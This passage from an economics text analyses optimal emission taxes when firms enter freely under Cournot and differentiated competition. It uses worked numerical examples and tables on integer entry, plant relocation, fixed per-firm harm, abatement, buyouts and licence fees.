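Each increase of 10 in the tax removes one firm and 10 units of output, and every remaining firm still sells 10 units. Each firm has a fixed cost of 100, so fixed cost per unit is 10 at every tax rate.

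Each unit therefore costs society a constant 50, made up of 10 for production, 10 for fixed costs and 30 for harm. Given that cost, the best outcome is to sell to everyone who will pay at least 50 and to no one else. A tax of 30 achieves this because firms then charge 50.

Raising the tax to 40 saves the fifth firm's fixed cost of 100. But buyers lose 10 units that were worth an average of 55 each to them and cost society 40 each in production and harm. This loses 150, so welfare falls by 50. There are still too many firms at a tax of 30, since two would be best, but a higher tax cannot correct this because it removes firms only by shrinking the market they share.

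A licence fee, by contrast, makes firms larger without adding to the cost of each unit. *Two-Part Tax for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Entry* (Park and Lee, 2010) shows that a fee combined with an output tax can correct both output and entry. An emission tax acts partly like a licence fee if some of a firm's emissions do not depend on its output, and the optimal tax can then exceed d even with linear demand.

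### When firms come in whole numbers

A real industry cannot have 4.3 firms, which changes the optimal tax in the running example. At a tax of 30, the fifth firm just breaks even, and at a slightly higher tax it stays out. The other four then sell 12 units each instead of 10, and welfare jumps from 1,250 to about 1,328, the highest any tax can achieve.

The gain reverses the loss that the fifth firm's entry caused. The surviving firms can stay at 12 units because each earns a profit of about 44, which is not enough to attract a fifth firm. If fractions of a firm could enter, entry would continue until profit was zero and each full-sized firm was back to 10 units. The tax increase therefore satisfies the general rule, since it makes the surviving firms larger.

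The improvement leaves buyers worse off by 98, because the price rises from 50 to 52, while the four firms together gain 176. Established firms might therefore welcome a tax increase if they expected it to drive out a rival but not them.

Because the number of firms must be a whole number, a low tax can also do more harm. With five firms and no entry, the best tax was 18 and welfare was 1,300. If the regulator set the same tax when firms could enter, a sixth firm would enter and welfare would fall to about 1,199.

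The fifth firm leaves at a tax of just over 30, and it is a coincidence that marginal damage is also 30. In the next table, only the fixed cost changes, and only slightly. In each row, the best tax is just high enough to keep one more firm out.

| Fixed cost (F) | Best tax (just above) | Firms at that tax | Welfare at a tax of 30 | Welfare at the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 27.4 | 5 | 1,350 | 1,369 |
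| 90 | 23.6 | 5 | 1,300 | 1,339 |
| 95 | 31.5 | 4 | 1,275 | 1,333 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 4 | 1,250 | 1,328 |
| 110 | 27.1 | 4 | 1,288 | 1,313 |

The best tax is above marginal damage in some rows and below it in others, with no simple pattern. When the fixed cost rises from 90 to 95, the best number of firms achievable with a tax drops from five to four, and the best tax jumps from 23.6 to 31.5. As the fixed cost rises further, a lower tax is enough to keep the fifth firm out, so the best tax gradually falls again.

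A regulator could raise welfare by up to 6% here by choosing the right threshold instead of a tax of 30, which is more than the gains from allowing for curvature. But finding the threshold requires a precise estimate of firms' fixed costs, and those costs would have to be nearly the same for every firm. The gain also shrinks as the number of firms grows. If the fixed cost were 4, 29 firms would enter at a tax of 30, and a slightly higher tax that kept one of them out would raise welfare by only about 4, on a total of 1,682.

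Schoonbeek and de Vries examine the smallest version of this problem, in which an established monopolist faces a single potential entrant. The government can tax lightly and allow a duopoly, or set the tax just high enough to keep the entrant out. In their numerical illustration, when marginal damage rises from 1.35 to 1.40 per unit of emissions, the government's best choice switches from a duopoly to a monopoly, and the optimal tax jumps from 0.36 to 1.33. At the higher level of damage, the monopolist also prefers this outcome, because it earns 4.50 with the high tax and no rival, but would earn 4.21 with a lower tax and a rival.

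They point out that an entrant with a small fixed cost is hard to deter, so the tax needed to keep it out exceeds marginal damage. However, their welfare formulas imply that the government would never set such a tax, because welfare is higher with the duopoly. The best tax in this model is therefore always below d, whereas in the running example, which also has linear demand, the best tax with F = 95 is above d.

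### When a tax moves plants abroad

Jumps can be much larger when firms decide where to produce as well as whether to produce. Markusen, Morey and Olewiler (1990), in *Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations Are Endogenous*, model two regions with one potential producer based in each. A producer can stay out of the market, run one plant at home and export, or run a plant in each region. It pays one fixed cost for the firm and another for each plant, and shipping between regions is costly. Only one region taxes pollution. Markusen, Morey and Olewiler solve the model numerically because its equations do not yield a general formula for the best tax.

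In the main example, each unit of output does harm of 3.5, and without a tax both firms run a plant in each region. As the tax rises from zero, welfare in the taxing region at first increases only slowly. At a tax of 0.425, the foreign firm supplies the region by exporting from its home plant, while the local firm keeps both its plants. Welfare peaks at this rate, at 67,625, compared with 59,280 without a tax. The best tax is therefore about an eighth of marginal damage. A higher rate reduces pollution further, but buyers and the local firm lose more than the region gains from the cleaner environment.

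A regulator who took plant locations as given would set the tax at 3.5 and expect welfare of 61,730. But both firms would stop producing in the region, and the foreign firm would serve it from abroad. Welfare would be 66,000, which is more than the regulator expected but less than under the best tax. If harm were 20% higher, at 4.2 per unit, the best outcome would be no production in the region. Any tax of 0.79 or more would achieve this, so the same mistake would not reduce welfare.

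The mistake is far more serious in an example with lower fixed costs per firm and higher fixed costs per plant. Without a tax, each firm has a single plant at home and exports to the other region, and welfare is 58,556. Small taxes reduce welfare because they put the local firm at a disadvantage. At a tax of 0.275, however, the local firm opens a plant abroad to serve its foreign customers. Pollution at home drops but the firm's profit does not, and welfare jumps to 66,812. Like the tax just above 30 in the running example, this tax is the best one because it is barely high enough to trigger the change.

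A regulator who ignored the possibility of such a change would choose a subsidy of 1.5 per unit and expect welfare of 61,292. But the subsidy would lead the foreign firm to open a second plant in the region, and welfare would fall to 33,483. That is 43% lower than with no policy, although Markusen and colleagues report 57%.

These examples depend on their chosen numbers. In them, pollution harms only the region where the plant operates, and the government ignores harm abroad, so it has a reason to push pollution elsewhere. When the local firm moves its export production, the government counts the whole reduction in local pollution as a gain, even though people near the new plant now bear the harm. A government that also counted their losses would have much less reason to set a tax just high enough to make the firm move.

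## Harm that rises with output and harm that comes with each firm

In the markets considered so far, a firm that sells twice as much does twice the harm, but at many plants harm is not proportional to output. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, give the example of a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. Two small steelworks may therefore do more harm than one large one with the same total output. In such an industry, excess entry increases harm as well as fixed costs.

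### What price-taking firms should pay

Carlton and Loury assume that firms take the price as given, can enter freely and pay a tax on each unit of output. The tax raises a firm's average cost by the same amount at every level of output, so the size at which average cost is lowest does not change. The tax can reduce the number of firms but not change their size. It is enough on its own only if harm depends on the industry's total output and not on how many firms produce it. Otherwise the regulator also needs a lump-sum tax or subsidy for each firm.

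Whether a firm should pay or receive the lump sum depends on the output elasticity of emissions (μ), the percentage rise in a firm's emissions when its output rises by 1% at a given tax. If μ is one half at every size, an output tax set at marginal damage collects half of the harm a firm does, and the lump sum should collect the other half. If μ is instead 2, the tax collects twice the harm, so the firm should get half of its payment back, for example through an exemption for half of its output.

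A tax on emissions achieves this without a separate lump sum, because each firm pays marginal damage times its emissions. *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality* (Spulber, 1985) shows that an emission tax is efficient when small firms can enter and leave freely. Giving every firm the same emission limit is inefficient because firms pay nothing for emissions within the limit, so too many firms enter and the industry pollutes too much.

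Hamilton (1998) studies a similar problem with accidents in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, where price-taking firms can spend money to make accidents less likely. The right output tax and safety subsidy lead a fixed number of firms to choose the best output and level of care, but they bring in the wrong number of firms in the long run. Making firms liable for all the harm they do leads to the best output, level of care and number of firms.

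In Hamilton's example, the harm from an accident is a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the square of the firm's output. If the fixed amount quadruples, the best size for a firm doubles and the industry has fewer firms. If the amount that depends on output grows, firms shrink and new ones may enter. Hamilton shows that small firms could have entered hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing quickly, even if every firm could pay its claims in full. This questions a common explanation for the entry that Ringleb and Wiggins had found in those years, which they thought happened because owners were using firms with few assets to escape claims.

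### When the tax makes surviving firms larger

If firms have market power, making them pay for all their harm does not bring in the right number of them. Sugeta (2017) derived the best emission tax under Cournot competition and free entry when emissions can rise faster or more slowly than output. If a higher tax cuts total emissions, the best tax exceeds marginal damage when

ε < n(1 − μ)

Here ε is demand curvature and n is the number of firms. Suppose each firm sells 15 units and emits 20 units of pollution, 5 of which come from running the plant regardless of output. Raising output by 1%, or 0.15 units, raises emissions by 0.75%, so μ is 0.75. The remaining quarter, 1 − μ, is the share of emissions that does not vary with output. If no emissions are fixed, μ is 1 and the condition becomes ε < 0, the earlier result that demand must be concave.

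To see why the fixed share matters, let k be the emissions that a firm causes however little it makes, and let each unit of output add one more. The firm's tax bill is tk + tq. The second part raises the cost of every unit, but the first part is the same whatever the firm sells, so it works like a fixed charge. The zero-profit condition becomes

−p′(Q) × q² = F + tk

A higher tax therefore increases the sum that each firm must recover from its margins. With linear demand, some firms leave and the others grow until they can cover that sum. Because the survivors grow, the best tax is above marginal damage.

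Convex demand counteracts this. Suppose a small tax increase adds 1 to each firm's tax bill, and no firm changes its size. Each firm then has to recover 1 − μ more from its margins. But buyers buy less at the higher price, and if demand is steeper there, margins widen and bring each firm an extra ε/n. If this is less than 1 − μ, firms make losses at their old size, so some leave and the rest grow. Rearranging this inequality gives Sugeta's condition.

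With five firms and an elasticity of 0.7, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.5. The convex demand curve in the previous section has a curvature of 1.5, so at any lower elasticity the optimal tax for that curve would be above marginal damage rather than below it.

When marginal cost is constant and emissions consist of a fixed and a proportional part, the size of the gap follows from

t = d + (mq/e) × [n(1 − μ) − ε] ÷ [1 + μ − ε(1 − μ) + n(1 − μ)²]

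where e is emissions per firm, so that mq/e is what a firm earns from its margins for each unit it emits. If μ is 1, then e equals q in the running example and the formula reduces to t = d − m × ε/2, as before.

In the next table, each firm in the running example emits a fixed 5 units plus one for every unit it sells. The other numbers are unchanged, and the number of firms can be fractional.

| Policy | Firms | Output per firm | Price | Welfare |
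|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 8.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | −400 |
| Best tax on output (45) | 3.5 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 613 |
| Emission tax equal to marginal damage (30) | 2.8 | 15.8 | 55.8 | 976 |
| Best emission tax (33.8) | 2.4 | 16.4 | 60.2 | 989 |

Without a tax, the industry does more harm than its product is worth. The output tax leaves every firm producing 10 units, as in Carlton and Loury's competitive industry, so each small firm still adds 5 units of fixed emissions. Taxing emissions instead, at a rate equal to marginal damage, raises welfare by 364, and moving to the best rate adds only 13. A regulator who has to choose what to study first should therefore find out whether the tax covers the fixed emissions before working out the exact rate.

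### When a higher tax raises emissions

Sugeta's condition applies only if a higher tax cuts total emissions. In his model, a higher tax always does this when the number of firms is fixed, but under free entry he found two kinds of industry in which it raises emissions.

In one case, emissions rise more slowly than output, demand is very convex and there are many firms. A tax increase then raises the price so much that it attracts new firms, each with its own fixed emissions. With constant marginal cost, a μ of 0.5 and ten firms, the curvature of demand has to be above 8. A demand curve with a constant price elasticity is that convex only if a 1% price rise reduces sales by less than about 0.14%.

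In the other case, emissions rise faster than output and demand is very concave. The tax drives some firms out, and the remaining firms expand so much that total emissions rise. For this to happen with five firms and emissions that rise with the square of output, the curvature of demand must be below −8, which means the price would have to fall with a power of output greater than nine.

A regulator is unlikely to face demand curves this extreme. If total emissions did rise with the tax, Sugeta's inequality would have to be reversed, because whether the tax is above or below marginal damage depends on the change in emissions as well as in firm size.

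### When each firm does the same harm whatever it sells

At the opposite extreme from proportional harm, μ is zero and each firm does harm h simply by operating, so a tax on the harm is a charge T per firm. Sugeta's condition becomes ε < n. When marginal cost is constant, this is also the condition for an entrant to reduce existing firms' output, an effect called business stealing. The charge should therefore exceed the harm wherever there is business stealing.

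With linear demand the charge has a simple formula. Let p = a − Q, where a is the demand intercept, the price at which buyers stop buying altogether. If marginal cost is constant, the free-entry condition from the running example holds with the charge added to the fixed cost:

(a − c)² ÷ (n + 1)² = F + T

Mankiw and Whinston's condition for the best number of firms changes in the same way, with the harm added to the fixed cost:

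(a − c)² ÷ (n + 1)³ = F + h

The left-hand side of the free-entry condition is n + 1 times as large, because only a fraction 1/(n + 1) of a further entrant's sales are new. F + T must exceed F + h by the same factor. The best charge is therefore

T = h + n(F + h)

Suppose that the demand intercept exceeds marginal cost by 60 (a − c = 60), the fixed cost is 100 and each firm causes harm of 33.3. Two firms are then best, and the charge per firm is 300, nine times the harm. With two firms in the market, only a third of an entrant's sales are new, so only a third of what it earns from its margins is a gain to society. It therefore has to earn 400 to add the 133.3 that it costs society. The fixed cost and the charge add up to 400, so no firm enters for less.

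Without a charge, five firms would enter and welfare would be about 1,083. A charge equal to the harm would leave 4.2 firms and raise welfare to 1,174, while the charge of 300 leaves two firms and raises it to 1,333. Having two firms instead of five saves 300 in fixed costs and 100 in harm, but loses 150 because the firms sell less. Buyers pay a higher price, and the government collects 600.

Most of the charge does not depend on harm. If h is zero, the charge is still nF, which is 230 in this market. The next table shows how little the charge changes with the harm.

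| Harm per firm (h) | Best number of firms | Best charge (T) | Charge as a multiple of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 230 | – |
| 16.7 | 2.1 | 266 | 16 |
| 33.3 | 2.0 | 300 | 9 |
| 66.7 | 1.8 | 364 | 5.5 |

Doubling the harm from 33.3 to 66.7 raises the charge by only about a fifth, so a regulator could not apply the multiple of nine to another industry, or even to a new estimate of harm in the same one. The multiple is large because the harm is small compared with the fixed cost and because an entrant takes so many of its sales from rivals.

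Mankiw and Whinston, whose model has no external harm, suggested a tax on entry such as a licensing fee. Cato and Matsumura (2017), in *Entry-License Tax*, confirm that the best fee is positive when an established firm faces entrants, marginal costs rise with output, and the market is large enough. The fee reduces the number of entrants and total output, but each remaining firm produces more. Welfare rises because the remaining firms replace some of an excluded entrant's output at a marginal cost below the entrant's average cost.

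Price-taking firms should pay only h. Carlton and Loury's formula gives this amount when harm comes with each firm, and making firms liable for their harm would collect the same amount. Any charge above h corrects for market power.

When the number of firms must be a whole number, the best charge depends even less on the harm each firm does. In the example, a third firm would earn 225 before its fixed cost of 100, so any charge above 125 keeps it out, while the second firm stays as long as the charge is no more than 300. Two firms are best for any harm between zero and 150, so any charge above 125 and up to 300 is right whether a firm does no harm or harm of 33.3. If the harm is between 125 and 150, a charge equal to the harm is enough to keep the third firm out.

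### When firms can clean up

Firms that can clean up their emissions may respond to a tax in the opposite way. Suppose each unit of output again causes one unit of emissions, but a firm can remove w units with a filter or scrubber at a cost of w²/2. Engineers call this end-of-pipe clean-up, because it treats the waste without changing the production process. Gautier and Fikru use the same cost function.

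Removing one more unit costs w and saves the firm t in tax, so it removes w = t units. This saves it t² in tax at a cost of t²/2, and the other half is a gain that does not depend on how much it sells. With linear demand of slope one, the zero-profit condition becomes

q² = F − t²/2

The gain from clean-up works like a subsidy to each firm because it reduces the fixed cost that sales must cover. Smaller firms can therefore survive, and output per firm falls as the tax rises. Under the general rule for free entry, the best tax is then below marginal damage as long as a higher tax cuts total emissions.

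Sugeta's elasticity leads to the same conclusion. At a given tax, a firm removes the same amount of emissions whatever its output, so its remaining emissions rise by a larger percentage than its output does. For example, if it makes 10 units and removes 4, a 1% rise in output adds 0.1 units to emissions of 6, and μ is about 1.7. Because μ is above 1, the right-hand side of Sugeta's condition is negative, and linear demand does not satisfy it.

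The next table uses the running example with marginal damage of 6 instead of 30, because a tax of 30 would make it profitable for firms to remove all their emissions.

| Tax | Firms | Output per firm | Removed per firm | Total emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 80.0 | 2,720 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 62.3 | 2,801 |
| 4.2 (best) | 8.0 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 42.7 | 2,830 |
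| 6 (marginal damage) | 8.3 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 2,808 |

Raising the tax from 4.2 to 6 avoids harm worth about 105. Firms spend about 79 more on clean-up, and the fall in sales costs another 19, so the increase would be worthwhile if the number of firms stayed the same. But more and smaller firms end up sharing the market, and the extra 29 they spend on fixed costs makes the higher tax a mistake.

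As the tax increases, the number of firms first falls and then rises. Gautier and Fikru found the same pattern in a numerical example of their more complicated model, where an established company buys some of the entrants. The number of new firms falls until the tax reaches about 0.2, then rises as the tax increases to 0.4. Gautier and Fikru focus on low taxes, at which the extra cost to firms outweighs the savings from clean-up, and consider this the more realistic case.

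Sugeta reads Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas as showing that the best tax can exceed marginal damage when demand is linear and the marginal cost of clean-up does not depend on output. The market in the table has both features, yet its best tax is 30% below marginal damage. These two features are therefore not enough to produce the higher tax in their paper, *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*.

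The best tax also depends on how firms clean up. If a filter costs the same to run at a large plant as at a small one, each firm that enters adds its own cheap clean-up. If firms switch to a cleaner fuel instead, the cost usually rises in proportion to output. Doubling output then doubles both emissions and the cost of clean-up, so μ is 1 again and the tax does not change the size of firms. With linear demand, the best tax then equals marginal damage.

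The final table compares the main cases, all with linear demand, constant marginal cost and free entry. The elasticities are those at the best tax.

| Type of harm | Output elasticity of emissions (μ) | Effect of a higher tax on output per firm | Best tax | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to output | 1 | None | Equal to marginal damage | 30, with marginal damage of 30 |
| The same for each firm | 0 | Rises | Above the harm per firm | 300, with harm of 33.3 per firm |
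| Mixed: part fixed, part proportional | 0.77 | Rises | Above marginal damage | 33.8, with marginal damage of 30 |
| Proportional, with end-of-pipe clean-up | 1.8 | Falls | Below marginal damage | 4.2, with marginal damage of 6 |

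## Product variety and entry in hope of a buyout

In the markets discussed so far, every firm sells the same product, so a new firm benefits buyers only by lowering the price. When products differ, a new firm also adds a variety that some buyers prefer to those already on sale. A paint maker that launches a hard-wearing paint charges one price for it, so buyers who would have paid much more keep the difference. The paint maker has no reason to count their gain when it decides whether to enter. A product can therefore be worth more to buyers than it costs to supply, yet not earn enough to cover its fixed cost, so free entry can bring in too few firms.

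In *Environmental taxes in monopolistic competition*, Vetter (2001) points out that this problem would disappear if each firm could charge every buyer the most that buyer would pay. The firm would then collect the whole value of its product, and a Pigouvian tax alone would make the market efficient.

Business stealing works in the opposite direction. The more closely a new product resembles existing ones, the more of its sales come from rivals and the less new value it creates.

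### Cournot competition with different products

Suppose that in the running example an extra unit sold still lowers a firm's own price by 1 but lowers each rival's price by only γ. The products are identical if γ is 1 and unrelated if γ is 0. A firm's margin still equals its output, and under free entry its margin times its output still equals the fixed cost of 100. Each firm therefore sells 10 units whatever the tax, and the tax changes only the number of firms.

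| Effect on a rival's price (γ) | Firms at a tax of 30 | Best whole number of firms at that tax | Best tax | Firms at the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 35 | 25.5 | 45.5 |

At a tax of 30, too many firms enter in all three markets. Yet where products differ, the best tax is below marginal damage, so even more firms enter. If a planner reduced the number of firms directly, the remaining ones would each produce more. With a higher tax, each remaining firm still produces 10 units, so the only effect is fewer varieties.

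When a firm that just breaks even closes, society loses t − d per unit of emissions, as before, and buyers now also lose a variety. If γ is 0.5, they value the firm's 10 units at 25 more than another 10 units of the existing products, or 2.5 per unit. The best tax is lower than marginal damage by the same amount:

t = d − m × (1 − γ)/2

The gap is never more than half the margin, and it disappears when products are identical.

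In this model, too few firms enter only if products are distant substitutes and fixed costs are high. When γ is 0.1 and the fixed cost is 400, eleven firms enter at a tax of 30, but twelve would be best.

Fujiwara (2009), in *Environmental policies in a differentiated oligopoly revisited*, found that even the sign of the best tax depends heavily on how much products differ and on whether firms can enter. Gautier, in *Horizontal product differentiation, pollution abatement and emission taxes under Cournot oligopoly*, reports that the tax can be positive or negative when the number of firms is fixed. In the running example with five firms and no entry, the best policy is a tax of 18 if products are identical, a tax of 10 if γ is 0.5, and a subsidy of about 13 if γ is 0.1. Firms with more distinctive products face less competition, so they keep wider margins, which lowers the best tax.

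These figures assume that each unit of emissions does the same harm. Total output also rises as products become more distinctive, so if marginal damage rises with total emissions, the best tax may rise instead. In Fujiwara's model, the weight the government puts on pollution determines which effect is larger.

Gautier's *Horizontal product differentiation and policy adjustment in the presence of abatement subsidies* (2014) extends Fujiwara's model to firms that can clean up their emissions and a government that can also tax or subsidise output. With free entry and end-of-pipe clean-up, the best policy combines an emission tax below marginal damage with a tax on output. The emission tax rises as products become more differentiated.

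When firms cannot clean up, Gautier's formula sets the emission tax equal to marginal damage, however different the products are. The formula includes what buyers gain from lower prices but seems to leave out what they gain from another variety. Including that gain gives the lower rate derived above.

### The Dixit–Stiglitz model and the circular city

Requate's survey covers two other standard models of markets with different products. In the first, which Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1977, there are many firms, each too small to affect the market as a whole. If a firm raises its price by 1%, it loses σ per cent of its sales. Each firm adds a fixed percentage to its marginal cost, so its margin is

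m = (c + t) ÷ (σ − 1)

A higher tax therefore widens the margin, so a firm can cover its fixed cost with fewer sales. With σ at 5 and the costs of the running example, a firm has a margin of 8 and sells 12.5 units at a tax of 22. At a tax of 30, its margin is 10 and it sells 10 units. Under the general rule for free entry, this fall in output per firm is a reason to set the tax below marginal damage.

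How far the best tax falls below d depends on how buyers respond to higher prices across the whole group of products. If their total spending is fixed, the number of firms does not change with the tax, because each firm needs revenue of 500 to break even whatever the tax. The best tax is then d − m, as if entry were impossible. In the example it is 22, which brings the price down to 40, the full social cost of a unit.

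If higher prices lead buyers to spend less on the group, the tax also drives out varieties, and the best rate is lower still. At σ = 5, a firm's revenue is 80% of what its variety is worth to buyers, so when a firm that just breaks even closes, buyers lose more than the firm's costs. The best tax never exceeds marginal damage, but it comes very close if buyers' total demand hardly responds to prices.

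Vetter studies a similar market in which some products have higher fixed costs than others and firms pollute by using a resource. Under a Pigouvian tax, products enter in the right order, from lowest fixed cost to highest, but too few firms survive because each collects only part of its product's value. Even when the regulator can tax each firm separately, the best rates are strictly below the Pigouvian rate and there are still too few firms.

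The second model is Steven Salop's circular city. Buyers live around a circle, and each buys one unit from the firm with the lowest price, including travel cost. Distance can also stand for how much a product differs from what a buyer prefers. Firms set prices instead of quantities.

Suppose there are 100 buyers, a full trip round the circle costs 64, and each firm has a fixed cost of 100. Eight firms enter, although four would be best. With four firms instead of eight, buyers would spend 200 more on travel in total, but total fixed costs would fall by 400.

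Despite this excess entry, no output tax rate is better than any other as long as every buyer still buys one unit. Every firm adds the whole tax to its price, so sales, pollution and the number of firms stay the same.

The tax matters only if firms can clean up. If they switch to a cleaner input whose cost rises in proportion to output, the best tax equals marginal damage, because the tax changes only clean-up. If they use the filters described in the previous section, with marginal damage of 6, the best tax is about 4.5. The savings from filters attract still more firms to a market that already has too many.

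### When an established company buys the entrants

Some founders hope to sell their firm to a larger company. Gautier and Fikru give the example of the electricity company E.ON, which bought the energy start-ups Greenhouse and Lemonbeat. Their model has four stages:

1. The regulator sets the emission tax.
2. New firms enter until an independent firm makes no profit.
3. An established company with several plants buys a share of the new firms and leaves the rest independent.
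4. The company and the independent firms choose output and emissions in Cournot competition.

The company buys start-ups up to the point where each of its plants earns a given profit, r. The regulator counts this profit as part of welfare, along with the benefit to buyers, the tax revenue and the harm from pollution. Let A be the number of start-ups the company buys, and L what buyers lose through higher prices when the tax rises by 1. The best tax is then

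t = d + [L − E − r × (dA/dt)] ÷ (dE/dt)

L and total emissions E go together because raising the tax by 1 costs buyers L but brings in E in extra revenue from existing emissions. The last term in the brackets is the change in the company's profit from owning more or fewer plants. Gautier and Fikru also include a term for changes in profit per plant, which should be zero if each plant always earns r.

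If a higher tax cuts emissions, the best tax exceeds marginal damage when

r × (dA/dt) > L − E

The profit from extra acquisitions must therefore exceed customers' loss minus the tax revenue. This condition is harder to meet if the tax raises prices sharply or deters many start-ups that the company would have bought.

A higher tax can increase or reduce the share of start-ups that the company buys. Gautier and Fikru find that the share rises if it is already above a threshold, which depends on how much an independent firm produces compared with one of the company's plants. Independent firms respond to an acquisition by producing more, which makes the acquisition less profitable, and this response is stronger when they are larger.

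In their appendix's example, an established company starts with two plants alongside four independent firms, and the threshold is about 30%. At taxes up to 0.2, the share that the company buys can rise or fall with the tax, depending on which side of the threshold it starts on. At taxes between 0.2 and 0.4, it rises with the tax. The appendix does not calculate a best tax, so it does not show a case in which the rate exceeds marginal damage.

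The stated values also do not fit the model. The fixed cost is 0.001, and the gain from clean-up is half the square of the tax. At any tax above about 0.045, that gain alone exceeds the fixed cost, so free entry could not bring profits down to zero. To cover taxes up to 0.4, the fixed cost would have to be at least 0.08, 80 times the stated figure.

### What the acquisition result assumes

Gautier and Fikru assume that clean-up effects are small, so a higher tax reduces entry in their main analysis. The company may then buy a larger share of the new firms and still end up with fewer plants. The formula depends on the number of plants, not the share.

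Without clean-up, and with demand slopes of 1 as in the running example, the company's margin equals its total output, D, so it earns D² before fixed costs. Each plant must cover its fixed cost, F, and earn r, so the company has D²/(F + r) plants. If the company's product differs from that of the independent firms, a higher tax reduces D, so the company buys fewer start-ups and the acquisition term lowers the best tax.

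The best tax can still exceed marginal damage, but for a different reason. If the company sells one unit less, society loses the margin D but saves the fixed costs of 2D/(F + r) plants. The saving exceeds the loss only if r is less than F. With γ at 0.5 and the other numbers from the running example, the best tax is 33.2 if each plant must earn 20, 31.6 if it must earn 50, and equal to marginal damage if it must earn 100. More profitable acquisitions therefore lower the best tax here, whereas Gautier and Fikru expect a higher tax in industries where acquisitions are common and profitable.

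Gautier and Fikru take the profit r as given, but acknowledge that emission taxes could in practice affect how profitable acquisitions are. A company would normally compare its total profit with and without another purchase, and a tax could change that comparison. The model also has only two varieties, one made by the company and the other by the independent firms. A new firm only adds to the supply of one of them, so the model leaves out the variety gain that favours a lower tax.

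Acquisitions in the model also cost nothing, so founders receive no payment and the prospect of selling gives them no reason to enter. Gautier and Fikru consider a case in which profits from acquisitions attract more firms, and conclude that a higher tax is then needed to reduce entry to the optimal number. But because the purchase price is zero, those profits go to the acquiring company, not the founders.

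In the running example, suppose products are identical again and each entrant's founders have a one-in-five chance of selling the firm for 100 more than it would otherwise earn. Suppose also that the sale does not change how much any firm produces. The expected gain of 20 works like a subsidy, so a firm needs to earn only 80 from selling its product. At a tax of 30, about 5.7 firms enter instead of 5, and each sells 8.9 units instead of 10.

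The best tax is now 32.2. The extra payment only moves money from one owner to another, but it attracts firms whose fixed costs use up resources, so the tax has to offset 20 per firm, or about 2.2 per unit. If the company paid more because it could make better use of the start-up's technology, the payment would reflect a benefit to society, and there would be less reason to raise the tax.

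## Licence fees, competition policy and the timing of the tax

In the buyout example, a licence fee of 20 per firm would work better than a higher tax. A licence fee is a lump sum that each firm pays to operate, whatever its output or emissions. The fee would cancel the 20 that founders expect to gain from a sale, so the tax could go back to 30. Welfare would then be 1,250, compared with about 1,192 without a fee at the best tax of 32.2.

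A licence fee also helps when no firm enters in the hope of a buyout, because a single tax cannot correct external harm, low output and excess entry together. With a fixed number of firms, one tax rate can balance harm against market power because both concern total output, but excess entry concerns how many firms share that output. In the running example, each firm sells 10 units whatever the tax, so a tax high enough to leave only two firms would also cut total output to 20.

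### A fee with a lower tax

Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas found in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* that a licence fee combined with an emission tax below marginal damage can produce higher welfare than an emission tax above marginal damage with no fee. The fee limits entry, so the regulator can set the tax to suit the firms that remain.

If the regulator in the running example wants two firms, the best tax is zero, because two untaxed firms together sell the best output of 60. Each makes a profit of 800 before the licence fee, so it can pay a fee of up to that amount. A third firm would make a profit of about 406 before the fee, so any higher fee keeps it out. Welfare is 1,600, compared with 1,250 under the single tax of 30 and about 1,328 under a tax just high enough to deter the fifth firm.

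Saving three fixed costs accounts for 300 of the gain of 350 over the tax of 30. The other 50 comes from selling ten more units, which are worth an average of 45 each to buyers and cost society 40 each. The price falls from 50 to 40, and buyers gain 550. Buyers lost 450 when the regulator cut the number of firms to two but kept the tax at 30.

The people harmed by the emissions are worse off, because emissions rise from 50 to 60 and do 300 more damage. With a fee of 800, government revenue rises by only 100, which would not be enough to compensate them fully.

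The next table gives the best tax for each number of firms and the licence fees at which exactly that many firms enter. Total output is 60 in every row.

| Firms | Best tax | Fee per firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | 1,500 to 3,500 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 0 | 406 to 800 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 10 | 156 to 300 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 15 | 56 to 125 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 to 44 | 1,300 |

One firm would be best, but the regulator would have to subsidise a polluting monopolist by 30 per unit and recover the money through the licence fee. If that were politically impossible, the regulator could admit two firms instead, which would lower welfare by only 100.

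A licence fee can also replace a tax that keeps a rival out. In the example from Schoonbeek and de Vries with marginal damage of 1.40, the government deters the entrant with a tax of 1.33, and welfare is 6.45. A fee of about 3.6 on the entrant would deter it without any tax, and welfare would be 8.25. Even without a tax, the monopolist sells less than the amount that maximizes welfare, and the high tax reduces its output further.

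If firms can clean up their emissions, the regulator needs an output subsidy as well as a licence fee and an emissions tax. Suppose a fee limits entry to two firms in the earlier market with filters, where marginal damage is 6. The firms restrict output so much that the best policy on emissions alone is a subsidy of 36 per unit, which leaves neither firm a reason to run a filter. Welfare is then 3,328. If the regulator instead taxed emissions at 6 and subsidised output at 42 per unit, the firms would sell the same amount with their filters running, and welfare would be 3,364. The best single tax gave only 2,830, so limiting entry matters far more here than cleaning up.

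### What the regulator has to know

Park and Lee derived formulas for the tax and the fee in a market where marginal cost rises with output. The tax per unit is t = d − m, and the fee is m × q. A firm therefore pays d × q in total, which is marginal damage on every unit it makes. Its tax on one more unit is lower than marginal damage, however, so it has less reason to hold back output than if the tax were d.

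In the running example with two firms, a fee of m × q would be 900, and neither firm could then cover its fixed cost. Firms in Park and Lee's model can pay the whole fee because each produces the output at which average cost is lowest, so a price equal to marginal cost plus marginal damage also covers the fixed cost.

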